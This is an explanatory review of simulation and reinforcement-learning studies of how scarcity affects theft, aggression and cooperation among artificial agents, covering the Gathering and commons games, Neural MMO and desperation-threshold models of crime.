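Younger also tested famine by reducing the food supply step by step to nothing over two lifetimes, in a version where agents spared females and their own families. All the agents eventually died, and violence and revenge accounted for 22 per cent of deaths, compared with 12 per cent in the runs with constant food. Younger lists an increase in violence under scarcity among his main conclusions.

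His own figures weaken that conclusion. The 12 per cent comes only from the seven constant-food runs in which the population survived. In the 13 where it died out, killings made up 23 per cent of deaths, about the same as in the famine. Using only those 13 runs is not quite fair either, because violence happened to be worst in them. If all 20 runs count equally, the constant-food figure is roughly 19 per cent, which leaves little increase to attribute to the famine. The share of deaths also doesn't measure how frequent killings were. Hunger caused 56 per cent of deaths in the famine, so killings could have become more frequent without their share rising much.

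The famine also reduced the opportunities for theft. Hungry agents ate what they found on the spot, so few of them carried anything worth stealing and, in Becker's terms, the gain from theft fell.

When Younger quadrupled the food supply, so that the land could feed 400 agents, the population survived twice as often. Hunger fell from 17 to 4 per cent of deaths, but revenge rose from 9 to 15 per cent. More agents met each other, so more of them met someone they had a grudge against.

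Small changes in how agents react to an offence had large effects. When agents overlooked minor grievances, the population survived in 14 of 20 runs instead of 7. When they ran away from anyone they distrusted, the population survived in 19 runs, but hunger caused 45 per cent of deaths because agents that avoid each other cannot share food.

### The rule and the reason for it

Moore was unsatisfied with the documentation of combat in Sugarscape and built her own model, in which the decision to attack also depends on hunger. Her hunters cannot collect sugar themselves and live by robbing gatherers. A hunter normally attacks only gatherers poorer than itself, but a starving hunter also attacks richer ones.

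Moore's hunters often lose such fights. The chance that a hunter with wealth $w_h$ beats a gatherer with wealth $w_g$ is

$$0.15 + 0.30\,\frac{w_h^n}{w_h^n + w_g^n} + 0.55\,\frac{w_h^n}{w_h^n + w_0^n}$$

where $w_0$ is the wealth the hunter started with. Both fractions have the form of the contest success function used by economists, with accumulated wealth in place of effort and $n$ as the decisiveness. With $n = 1$, a hunter that has as much as its opponent and as much as it started with wins 57.5 per cent of the time. One that is down to a tenth of both wins about 23 per cent of the time, and the loser of a fight always dies. It may be sensible for a starving hunter to accept those odds, but Moore's hunters do not work that out. They accept them because she wrote a rule that makes them.

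None of these models can therefore show that hunger causes theft. Younger said that his 2004 model, whose agents have no interests or intentions, shows only what happens if agents follow its rules. Epstein and Axtell also claimed only that their rules are sufficient to produce a pattern, so quite different rules might also produce it. Masumori and Ikegami's language-model agents live in a similar world, but no written rule determines when they attack.

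Programmed agents are more informative about what a rule does to a population. Before running his model, Younger could not tell whether the deaths of thieves would leave a stable society of sharers. The deaths shifted populations towards sharing, because children inherited roughly their mother's altruism and less altruistic agents were more likely to die in fights, but too slowly to save most populations. Killing also could not make later generations less aggressive, because Younger drew each child's aggression at random.

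Paolucci and Conte compared the normative and strategic rules by their reproductive advantages. Selection of this kind can explain why a rule spreads, but not why an individual would start to steal when food runs short, since each agent keeps the rule it was born with. Younger suggested that later work use agents that learn from their own experience.

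## Trained agents: how aggression is learned when resources run short

An agent that learns from its own experience needs some way to work out which of its actions paid off. Many trained agents keep an estimate, written $Q(s,a)$, of the total reward that will follow if they take action $a$ in situation $s$. After every step they correct it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

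Here $r$ is the reward the agent just received, $s'$ is the situation it is now in, and $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because each estimate depends on the estimate for the next situation, an action that brings no reward itself can still become valuable if it leads to a situation with a high estimate. When several agents learn in the same world, each follows this procedure separately and treats the others as part of its surroundings, which change as the others learn. For example, an agent that gathers peacefully may do well until its neighbour learns to shoot, and then it has to learn again.

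### The Gathering game

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two agents in a grid world called Gathering. An apple is worth one point to whoever picks it up, and a new one grows in its place after a fixed number of steps. Agents can walk, turn, stand still or fire a beam straight ahead. An agent hit twice by the beam leaves the game for a fixed number of steps. Neither agent gains or loses points from the hit itself.

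Agents in Gathering cannot steal, because an apple turns into points as soon as an agent picks it up, and agents cannot take each other's points. They cannot starve either, so scarcity here means only that apples are in low supply. By keeping its rival away from apples that neither of them owns, an attacker gets apples the rival would have had. This falls outside predation as defined above, although the attacker gains for a similar reason.

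Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent was out of play after being hit. They trained agents for 40 million steps under each setting and counted how often the two agents fired while both were in play. Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences mostly appeared early in training, and when the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

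Each agent was trained in only one setting, so the experiment compares agents trained in scarcity with agents trained in plenty. It does not show what agents trained in plenty would do if the apples suddenly ran short.

### Why removing a rival pays when apples are few

A simple calculation accounts for both effects. Suppose $s$ apples appear per step and one agent can collect at most $c$ per step, because it has to walk to them. Two equally skilled agents then each collect $s/2$ or $c$, whichever is smaller, and an agent on its own collects $s$ or $c$, whichever is smaller. If it takes $k$ steps to hit the rival, and the rival then stays away for $T$ steps, attacking pays when

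$$T\,\big[\min(s,c) - \min(s/2,c)\big] \;>\; k\,\min(s/2,c)$$

The left side is what the attacker gains while it is alone, and the right side is what it fails to collect while it is aiming. In this invented example, $c$ is 0.5, aiming takes 10 steps and removal lasts 25:

| Apples appearing per step | Collected per step with the rival present | Collected per step alone | Apples lost while aiming | Apples gained during removal |
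|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

With one apple per step, the rival takes nothing that the attacker could have collected, so removing it wastes time. With 0.4 apples per step, every apple the rival eats is one the attacker misses. In the middle row, the result depends on how long the rival is removed. The attacker loses a net 1.5 apples if the removal lasts 25 steps, but gains 5 if it lasts 50.

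The incentive to attack in Gathering depends mainly on whether there are enough apples for both agents. Once there are too few, making apples even scarcer soon stops increasing it. If only 0.04 apples appear per step, an agent gives up 0.2 apples to aim and gains 0.5 by removing its rival, the same ratio as in the first row. Under the economists' usual contest formula, making both agents equally poor also left the incentive unchanged. The calculation ignores the possibility that the rival fires back, which would make any attack less attractive.

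The reward for an attack also comes late. Leibo and colleagues normally used a discount factor of 0.99, at which an apple 25 steps away counts for 78 per cent of an apple now, compared with 7 per cent at 0.9. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards attacked more readily, but even they did not learn to attack where apples grew back very quickly.

### A dilemma made of habits

In a *social dilemma*, temptation or fear leads each player to act in a way that leaves both worse off. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. In one standard version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who don't get 1 each. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 4, so each player scores higher by not cooperating, whatever the other does.

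An agent in Gathering takes up to a thousand steps, and whether it is peaceful or aggressive depends on its whole policy. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined a *sequential social dilemma*, a game of many steps in which the payoffs to whole policies form a social dilemma. To test whether Gathering is one, they labelled policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperative, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as uncooperative. They then played the policies against each other and averaged the scores.

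Most settings of Gathering that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. An aggressive agent facing a peaceful one could remove it and have all the apples to itself. Two aggressive agents removed each other in turn, so each had some time alone with the apples, unlike a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one. An agent could therefore become aggressive to gain an advantage or to avoid being the only victim.

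A second game, Wolfpack, also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with other kinds of social dilemma. Two agents, the wolves, chase a prey. When one touches it, each wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are that close. The wolves hunted together more when joint captures earned larger rewards and when wolves could be farther away and still share in a capture.

Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that larger networks made the harder behaviour in each game easier to learn. In Gathering, picking apples is easy and hardly depends on the other agent, while hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy, but wolves have to coordinate to arrive together.

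A payoff table cannot show this difference, because every player in it can already cooperate or attack. A contest success function also fixes in advance how effort turns into victory, while an agent in Gathering has to learn to aim. Peace among trained agents is therefore hard to interpret, because an agent that never attacks may have nothing to gain from attacking or may have failed to learn how.

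In Gathering, agents became less aggressive when Leibo and colleagues let them learn from a larger stock of past steps. The researchers suggest that extra experience of the other agent helps more with dodging attacks than with aiming them.

### A commons that can run out

Apples in Gathering grow back whatever the agents do. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples the agents left nearby. At each step, an empty site has no chance of growing an apple if there are none within two squares, a 1 per cent chance if there are one or two, 5 per cent if there are three or four, and 10 per cent if there are more. A site in a full patch therefore takes about 10 steps to regrow and a site in a thin patch about 100, while a patch picked bare stays bare until the game resets at step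 1,000.

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. It benefited from leaving some apples unpicked, since it would eat whatever grew back. In a group, another agent would probably eat any apple left behind. The agents could again fire a beam, and this time a single hit removed the target for 25 steps. As in Gathering, they could not take apples that another agent had collected, so theft was impossible.

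An agent's own score says little about how such a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures of the whole group:

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | the group's total reward per step | 600 points in 1,000 steps gives 0.6 |
| Equality | one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality | two agents with 30 and 10 points give 0.75 |
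| Sustainability | the average step at which agents collect rewards | a steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500; one that ends at step 500 gives about 250 |
| Peace | the average number of agents not removed by the beam | twelve agents with three away at any time give 9 |

Training went through three phases. The first, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, lasted about 900 episodes. The agents wandered around and ate the apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was near its peak. The agents found no use for the beam and fired it less and less.

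Then the agents became good at harvesting. In the phase called tragedy, they picked apples so fast that none could grow back, and at the height of this phase no apples were left by about step 500. At the lowest point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they acted at random. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports a loosely similar result in which reinforcement learning made language-model agents overload a shared resource more often when it was scarce.

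The last phase, maturity, began after about 1,500 episodes. Agents learned that when few apples were left, they could hit a rival and take the apples it would have eaten. As training went on, they also began to fire when more apples were left. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above where they had started.

The fighting helped because agents in time-out could not eat, which left fewer agents harvesting and gave the apples time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues trained agents without the beam, sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often emptied the map before the episode ended. The economists' simple model cannot produce this result because it has no resource that people can ruin by working too hard.

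Violence was still a poor way to protect the apples. By the end of training, an agent that used the beam earned more than one that did not, no matter how many others used it, so every agent had a reason to fire. But the average score was highest when seven agents never fired.

These results confirm part of the Gathering study, since conflict again began where apples were scarce. But agents that had learned to fight in a shortage kept fighting when there was more to eat, so the current amount of violence is an unreliable guide to how scarce resources currently are. Both studies come from DeepMind and share several researchers and a similar game, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

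### Holding territory

In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It settled in one part of the map, drove the others out and kept the apples there growing. The other eleven ranged more widely and generally used up the apples on the rest of the map. The armed agent ended up with more apples than they did.

The agent that could keep others out in the commons game behaved like an owner without being given any rule about property. Like the agent that had learned alone, it could leave an apple and eat it later. In Castelfranchi and colleagues' simulations, the norm of possession gave finders similar security through a written rule. In the commons game, the threat of the beam provided that security, but only for one agent.

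Perolat and colleagues then armed all twelve agents and changed the walls. Agents became more unequal when each area had a single entrance that was easy to guard than when it had several entrances or no walls. On one of the maps with single entrances, the first agent to learn how to keep others out lost its advantage as the others caught up. Where one area was also more fertile than the rest, the others never caught up. All the agents had the same abilities, so this inequality came from where the walls stood and which agent learned first.

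### Robbery in Neural MMO

*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes a game, modelled on online role-playing games with large numbers of players, in which agents can take food directly from each other. An agent gets one point for every step it stays alive. It starts with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 of health, and uses one unit each of food and water per step. It loses one unit of health per step for each of the two that has run out, so an agent that never eats or drinks dies after about 37 steps.

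An agent can gather food in the forest or fight for it. Stepping onto a forest tile brings 5 units of food and empties the tile, which then has a 2.5 per cent chance per step of growing back. Standing next to water brings 5 units of water, and the water never runs out. Each point of damage in a fight moves one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. A close attack does 10 points of damage, enough to kill a healthy agent at once, so it can bring 10 units of water and as much food as two forest tiles. Longer-range attacks do 1 or 2 points of damage.

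Agents here can rob and kill as well as produce, and they face all three kinds of scarcity: a limited supply of forest food, stores that run down, and death. But they move and attack in the same step, so fighting takes no time away from gathering, unlike in the economic models. The list of attacks also has no option not to attack, so an agent can avoid harming others only by keeping its distance or choosing an attack that does not reach them.

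Suarez and colleagues studied how competition affects skill. They did not vary the food supply or report how much food agents stole. In their main combat runs, the program aimed every attack at the weakest agent in view, so agents learned where to stand and which attack to use but did not choose their victims. After a few minutes of training, they had learned to avoid each other. Larger populations spread out over more of the map, and separately trained populations settled in different areas when there was enough room and food. So crowding can also scatter agents, which one would not expect from either of the DeepMind studies.

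*The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the game, in which combat lets agents "pilfer other agents' resources and cull the competition". On small maps, trained agents that only foraged lived for 132 steps on average when they played among themselves. Trained agents that also fought lived for 52 steps and killed about one other agent each, which suggests that most of them died in fights. On large maps, the averages were 356 and 57 steps.

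Fighting may still be the better choice for an individual. In tournaments against other kinds of agent, the trained fighters had a skill rating of 1,150. A programmed forager was rated only 900, although it lived for 252 steps when placed with other foragers like it. These results resemble a social dilemma in which foragers do best together but lose to fighters, but they are only suggestive because the foragers were programmed and took no account of what other agents did. A programmed fighter that attacked weaker agents and fled from stronger ones was rated 1,500. The trained fighters overtook it after further improvements raised their rating to 1,600.

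*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a later version of Neural MMO with equipment and trading, in which agents get gold and items mainly by defeating computer-controlled characters. *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023) adds professions and a global market to foraging and combat. Agents in these versions can fight and trade with each other, but it is less clear whether they can steal the goods that others sell. The *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cover worlds of 128 agents with all these features. Competitors won by completing tasks, so the rankings do not show whether a market makes agents less violent.

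### Barter without theft

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) built an economy in which agents grow, exchange and eat fruit but cannot steal it. Half the agents are apple farmers. An apple farmer always harvests two apples in one step from an apple tree, but has only a 5 per cent chance per step of harvesting two bananas from a banana tree, which takes 20 steps on average. However, it gets 8 points for eating a banana and only 1 for eating an apple. Banana farmers have the opposite skills and tastes, so both groups gain a great deal from trade.

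An agent trades by posting an offer, such as one apple for one banana. If another agent within four squares has posted a compatible offer, the program swaps the fruit at once, so neither can take the other's fruit without giving up its own. The agents learned to specialise and trade, and prices mostly fell when fruit became more plentiful and rose when it became scarcer, in line with standard economic theory.

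In other runs, Johanson and colleagues replaced the offers with simpler actions. An agent could drop a piece of fruit on the ground or give it to its nearest neighbour, who did not have to give anything back. Theft was now possible, but the agents soon stopped dropping or giving fruit at all. Two agents could discover a fair exchange by accident only if both gave up fruit at about the same time and place. There was no trust to exploit, so the result doesn't show whether these agents would have stolen.

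In the standard game, an agent that eats nothing for 30 steps starts losing a point per step until it eats. Trained agents almost never incur this hunger penalty, yet trade practically disappeared when Johanson and colleagues removed it.

Johanson and colleagues suggested two reasons why agents didn't learn to trade without the penalty. Agents ate fruit as soon as they picked it, so they had none left to trade. They also spent their time waiting for the fruit they liked and grew little of the fruit others wanted. To separate the two explanations, the researchers kept the penalty off and prevented agents from harvesting their preferred fruit. Trade then appeared, though later than in the standard game, so both explanations seem to be partly right.

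The threat of hunger therefore led these agents to carry spare food, which made trade possible. That food would also have been worth stealing, but the game did not allow theft. The study shows that hunger can encourage trade when agents cannot steal, but it did not test what they would do if they could choose between the two.

The learning method also mattered. With an older algorithm, none of the agents learned to trade in the same game, even though trade was just as profitable for them, and only eight of the sixteen ever did better than an agent that stands still and never eats.

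### How little is known about trained thieves

Few studies appear to give trained agents the option to steal as well as produce, and measure how often they steal. The first version of Neural MMO comes close but measures other things. More recent work mostly deals with food sharing, free-riding or fighting in general.

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes four agents that gather two kinds of food and learn to exchange them. They usually paired off, but in one trial an agent with little to offer got in the way when two others tried to trade. One of the traders learned to drop some of its spare greens away from the exchange, and the interfering agent went to eat them and left the other two alone. The paper compares this with tolerated theft, an idea from research on food sharing in which owners let others take food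 that isn't worth defending. The evidence comes from a single trial, and the agent got the food by obstructing a trade.

In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026), small groups of agents learn to cultivate plants, give up foraging and settle down. In larger groups, agents that the paper calls cheaters exploit the growers and undermine the shared investment in cultivation. This is close to stealing a harvest, but nobody owns the plants, and the cheaters take nothing from another agent's store. Cultivation survives in large groups if agents can pass it on across generations. The pressure to cheat comes from group size, which the study does not separate from food shortage.

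*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a world where agents gather food and water, fight, and get rewards when others with the same genes do well. It predicts, but has not yet shown, that under scarcity agents might help only those that share more than half their genes and attack the rest.

### Learning whom to punish

The beam can also serve as a punishment. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, studied two games in which agents have to share work. In one, berries of a given colour grow faster when more patches have that colour, so the group gains if everyone plants the same one. In the other, apples grow only if enough agents clean up the same type of pollution. In both games, an agent does best if it eats while others work. Nobody owns anything that others could steal,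 so the offences are shirking and doing the wrong kind of work.

The first hit from the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the agent for 25 steps and takes 10 points from it. An agent's colour shows what work it did last, or that it has recently eaten instead of working, so others can recognise a shirker even if they didn't see what it did.

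Each agent also uses a public record of who hit whom, and what the target looked like, to train a second network that predicts whether the group would punish an agent it sees. The modellers give each agent a small reward for hitting agents that the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for hitting any others. The incentive to punish along with the group is therefore built in, but the agents learn what the group punishes.

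Groups of these agents earned more in both games than groups without the second network. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from a change in how agents used the beam rather than from less firing. Agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed did worse than those with the full public record, but still better than agents without the second network. Gossip similarly helped respectful agents in Castelfranchi and colleagues' simulations.

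The agents sometimes learned bad rules. Half of them preferred red berries and half preferred green, but some groups planted blue ones, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early in training and punished those who did not work, the second network learned to classify planting blue as approved, and punishment kept agents planting it.

Vinitsky and colleagues also report that agents use the beam to compete for fruit, as in the 2017 games, and they suspect that one of the first rules agents learn may be to hit anyone who might reach a visible berry first. Punishment may therefore begin as ordinary competition that the group happens to share. The two can later conflict. In one test, the reward for punishing with the group and the penalty for hitting anyone else were both 0.9 points, less than an apple was worth, so an agent could profit from hitting a blameless rival if this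 won it one more apple. The group's earnings fell slightly in that test.

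## Why a hungry agent gambles on theft: the desperation threshold

In Gathering, an apple is worth one point whether the agent has collected two apples or two hundred. When an agent can starve, the value of food depends on how much the agent already has. One more unit keeps the agent alive if it is exactly one unit short, but is useless if the agent will die anyway. A *desperation threshold* is a level of resources below which an agent suffers a large additional loss, such as death. In this section, scarcity means low holdings combined with the threat of that loss, so it can occur even when the harvest is good.

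Suppose an agent needs 10 units of food by nightfall and has time for one more action. Work yields 1 unit for certain. Theft yields 5 units or costs 5, with equal chances. The agent's chance of surviving depends on how much it already has:

| Units in store | Work | Theft, penalty of 5 | Theft, penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
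| 16 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

An agent with 8 units that works ends the day with 9 and dies. If it steals, it ends with either 13 or 3, so it survives half the time. An agent with 12 units survives if it works but dies half the time if it steals. Under Becker's rule, which compares average gains, both agents should work, because work gains 1 unit and theft gains nothing on average. But the agent with 8 units has a reason to steal even without a taste for risk, because no other action can save it.

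Raising the penalty to 50 makes no difference to an agent with 8 units, even though theft now loses 22.5 units on average. If the theft fails, the agent dies under either penalty, 7 units short under the mild one and 52 short under the harsh one. The harsh penalty does matter to the agent with 16 units, which would survive losing 5 units but not 50.

### A small bird in winter

Biologists studied this kind of choice before anyone applied it to theft. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, trace it to a 1981 model by Stephens of a small bird that must eat enough during a winter's day to survive the night. Suppose the bird can feed in a place where the yield is steady or in one where it varies a lot. If its total for the day follows a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and it needs $R$, its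 chance of survival is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - R}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. Say the bird needs 10 units, and the standard deviation is 0.5 in the steady place and 2 in the variable one. If it can expect a total of 11 in either place, it survives 98 per cent of the time in the steady place and 69 per cent in the variable one. If it can expect only 9, the figures are 2 and 31 per cent. The bird should therefore play safe on a good day and gamble on a bad one, a pattern that biologists study as *risk-sensitive foraging*.

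Some herders seem to choose the same way. *The desperation threshold* (du Buisson de Courson, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes Mace's research on African households that keep camels, sheep and goats. Camels cope better with drought, but sheep and goats are more profitable. Households with small herds kept only sheep and goats, while those with large herds kept mostly camels. This was clear in three of the four groups Mace studied. The pattern fits the theory, but a household with very few animals may also be unable to afford a camel.

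### Working out the best policy

De Courson and Nettle (2021), in *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, put the threshold into a world where agents can produce together or steal from those who do. At each step, an agent picks one of three actions:

| Action | Change in the agent's holdings |
|---|---|
| Forage alone | 0 (costs 1 unit and returns 1) |
| Cooperate in a group of five | +0.2 if nobody in the group steals, −1 if somebody does |
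| Steal from a cooperating group | +5 two times in three, −10 one time in three |

Theft again gains nothing on average. The threshold is 0, and holdings can fall below it, like a debt. An agent below the threshold survives but loses 5 units of *fitness*, the quantity it tries to maximise, at every step.

De Courson and Nettle computed the best action for each situation by working backwards from the end. At the last step, fitness simply rises with holdings. One step earlier, the program takes each possible level of holdings $s$, from −50 to 50, and each possible risk $p$ that a cooperating group contains a thief. It calculates the expected fitness from each action and keeps the highest:

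$$f_t(s,p) = \max_{\text{action}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, f_{t+1}(s',p) - 5 \cdot \mathbf{1}(s' < 0) \,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the agent's holdings after the action, and the last term subtracts 5 if they are below zero. The program then repeats the calculation for each earlier step, using the values from the step after it, until the best action no longer changes.

Younger's agents stole when hungry because he programmed them to. De Courson and Nettle specified only the payoffs and the threshold, and found that stealing when poor was the best policy. An agent trained with the same payoffs should in principle learn something similar, but de Courson and Nettle did not train any agents.

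Four cases show roughly how the policy works if we ignore the random changes in holdings that the model adds at each step. An agent at −1 stays at −1 if it forages alone and reaches only −0.8 if it cooperates. Theft can take it to 4, so it steals no matter how honest the others are. An agent at −0.1 can get back above zero by cooperating once. An agent at 0.5 forages alone, because a thief in its group would push it below zero. An agent with plenty cooperates if the chance that its group contains no thief is above 1/1.2, or 83 per cent.

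### How a few thieves can end cooperation

De Courson and Nettle simulated a whole population of 500 agents that all followed the best policy. The program formed new groups at every step, and each agent estimated the risk of theft by observing 50 others.

When average holdings are 5.5 with a standard deviation of 3, about 3 per cent of agents start below zero. The others trust each other enough to cooperate, and everyone gets richer, including the few thieves, who also start to cooperate once they are above the threshold. If the standard deviation is 4 instead, about 8 per cent start below zero, and cooperation disappears within a few steps.

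According to de Courson and Nettle, cooperation collapses when about one agent in ten steals at the start. At that rate, the chance that all four of an agent's partners are honest is 66 per cent, short of the required 83 per cent. Cooperation is easier to sustain in smaller groups because the chance rises to 81 per cent with two partners.

After the collapse, the better-off agents forage alone and produce no surplus. The poorest still try to steal at every opportunity, but there are no cooperating groups left to steal from. A simulation that counted only successful thefts would therefore record no crime.

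Inequality leads to theft in this model only by pushing more agents below the threshold. A lower average has the same effect, so shared poverty also increases theft, which it doesn't do under the economists' usual contest formula. Du Buisson de Courson points out that if almost everyone were below the threshold, inequality could reduce theft by lifting some agents above it. The collapse is reversible. When de Courson and Nettle reduced inequality after 16 steps, a few agents crossed the threshold and stopped stealing, trust recovered, and the rest went back to cooperating.

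### Harsher penalties and better prospects

Cooperation in the model always collapses when the penalty for theft is close to zero. But raising the penalty from 10 units to 15 or 20 barely changes the level of holdings at which agents start to steal, even though theft loses 3.3 units on average when the penalty is 20.

Harsher penalties can also make things worse. In populations close to collapse, a penalty of 20 or 25 was enough to cause it. An agent at −1 that fails to steal falls to −11 under the default penalty and needs three successful thefts to get back above zero. Under a penalty of 25, it falls to −26 and needs six. One failed theft can therefore turn an agent briefly short of resources into a permanent thief.

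A higher *chance* of punishment works somewhat better. If nine thefts in ten fail, agents very close to the threshold try cooperating instead, which can prevent a collapse. The poorest agents still steal, because a one-in-ten chance of success is still their best option.

If theft becomes profitable on average because punishment is too light or too rare, the richest agents steal as well, and only those in the middle refrain. In the nightfall example, if the haul were 8 units instead of 5, theft with a penalty of 5 would gain 1.5 on average, more than work. Stealing would then risk the life of the agent with 12 units but not the one with 16.

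Agents also steal less when their situation is likely to improve on its own. In the model, a number $r$ sets how far an agent's holdings move towards the population average at each step, whatever the agent does. At the default of 0.1, an agent in debt mostly stays in debt. At 0.8, it can expect to be close to the average by the next step, so it steals only if it is much deeper in debt. Very high values of $r$ kept populations cooperative even when they were very unequal, but smaller increases in $r$ had little effect.

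*Why does poverty increase time discounting?* applies the threshold to choices between resources now and later. Agents just above or below the threshold put more weight on the present, while those with intermediate resources are patient. An agent just below the threshold would then have a second reason to prefer theft today to a harvest next week. For an agent just above it, impatience would favour theft, but the risk of falling below the threshold would discourage it.

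### Violence to keep thieves away

Agents that aren't desperate themselves may turn violent to avoid being robbed. In *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2023), each agent chooses between stealing, violence and submission. A thief tries to take 10 units from another agent and risks a penalty of 20. Violent agents fight back, and a coin toss decides who gets the 10 units. The loser is also injured. Violent agents sometimes attack harmless agents by mistake, so violence has a disadvantage even when there are no thieves.

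This violence protects what an agent already has, so it is not predation. Each thief looks at several possible victims and picks a submissive one if it can. But desperate agents steal even when everyone is violent and every theft means a fight. De Courson and colleagues therefore describe violence as a "deflector" that shifts theft to someone else without preventing it.

If a thief can choose among $n$ agents and a share $v$ of the population is violent, a submissive agent's risk of being robbed, compared with the average agent's, is

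$$\frac{1 - v^n}{1 - v}$$

When each thief has ten possible victims, a submissive agent's risk of being robbed is twice the average if half the population is violent, 6.5 times if 90 per cent are, and 9.6 times if 99 per cent are. The last few submissive agents therefore have a strong reason to become violent too. Being violent is also an advantage when violence is very rare, because a lone violent agent is never robbed and meets nobody who fights back. At intermediate levels of violence, mistaken fights become more frequent and can outweigh the protection from robbery.

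Violence can therefore persist after conditions improve. When de Courson and colleagues started with a peaceful population and raised the share of desperate agents, violence increased until, at about 3 per cent, every agent was either violent or stealing. A population that started violent stayed violent over much of the range below 3 per cent. Two equally poor populations can have very different levels of violence because one used to be poorer. A slightly larger reduction in poverty may end violence that a small reduction would leave unchanged.

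Agents in the 2023 model keep reconsidering what is best for them, whereas Perolat and colleagues' trained agents kept doing what they had learned in a shortage. The 2023 agents stay violent because any agent that gave up violence while the others did not would become the thieves' favourite target.

Violence persists in the model only if a violent reputation deters thieves well and desperate agents stay desperate for a long time. The model also gives agents this reputation even if they have never fought. De Courson and colleagues therefore claim only to have found a possible explanation for violence in poor neighbourhoods. *Misappropriating vulnerability* describes another common view, that concentrated poverty weakens the informal ties through which neighbours keep order. Some evidence does suggest that people arm themselves for protection. *Curbing the Epidemic of Community Firearm Violence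 after the Bruen Decision* cites a study of young people in deprived neighbourhoods, in which perceived violence in the community was the strongest predictor of carrying a gun.

### Does the threshold have to be sharp?

In a simulation, the modeller decides whether there is a threshold, but whether real people face one is an open question. De Courson and Nettle said in 2021 that nobody had shown such thresholds to be widespread. In *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* (2026), de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle base the threshold on needs that must be met in full. For example, a tenant who pays 90 per cent of the rent can still be evicted. An extra dollar is therefore worth a lot to somebody close to the threshold, but little to somebody far below or well above it.

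The nightfall example still works with a smoother threshold, but only up to a point. Suppose the chance of surviving the night with $x$ units is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(10-x)/w}}$$

where a larger $w$ means a more gradual threshold. If $w$ is 1, an agent with 8 units survives 27 per cent of the time if it works and 48 per cent if it steals, whether the penalty is 5 or 50. If $w$ is 3, an agent with 7 units survives 34 per cent of the time if it works. Theft gives it 36 per cent under the mild penalty but only 33 per cent under the harsh one, so the harsh penalty deters it.

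Harsher penalties therefore fail to deter only if the milder penalty would already leave the agent with almost nothing to lose. Du Buisson de Courson calls this level "rock bottom". He cites Blasco's study of several European countries, in which the number of unmet needs people had, such as a warm home or proper meals, stopped rising once income fell below about half the median. This could be rock bottom, but Blasco's explanation is that reported incomes this low are a poor guide to what people can afford.

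A further objection is that the theory can explain almost any result, because poor people who take risks can be assumed to be below the threshold and those who avoid risks above it. Du Buisson de Courson replies that researchers can ask people whether their basic needs are met, or set the threshold themselves in experiments.

### Do poor people behave as predicted?

Data on crime broadly fit the model. De Courson and Nettle cite a study of US counties in which poverty accounted for the whole link between inequality and property crime. Du Buisson de Courson cites Foley's research on American cities that pay most welfare at the start of the month, where crimes for material gain increased as the money ran out. But Becker's rule also predicts more theft where honest work pays badly, so these findings don't show that a desperation threshold causes the theft.

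*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments that tested the threshold directly. 1,000 British and American adults played a version of the 2021 model for money. In the third experiment, some players lost 20 cents for every round they spent below 200 points. Being below 200 more than tripled these players' odds of stealing, but made no difference for players without the threshold. Stealing lost points on average, so this is good evidence that a threshold can push people into a losing gamble.

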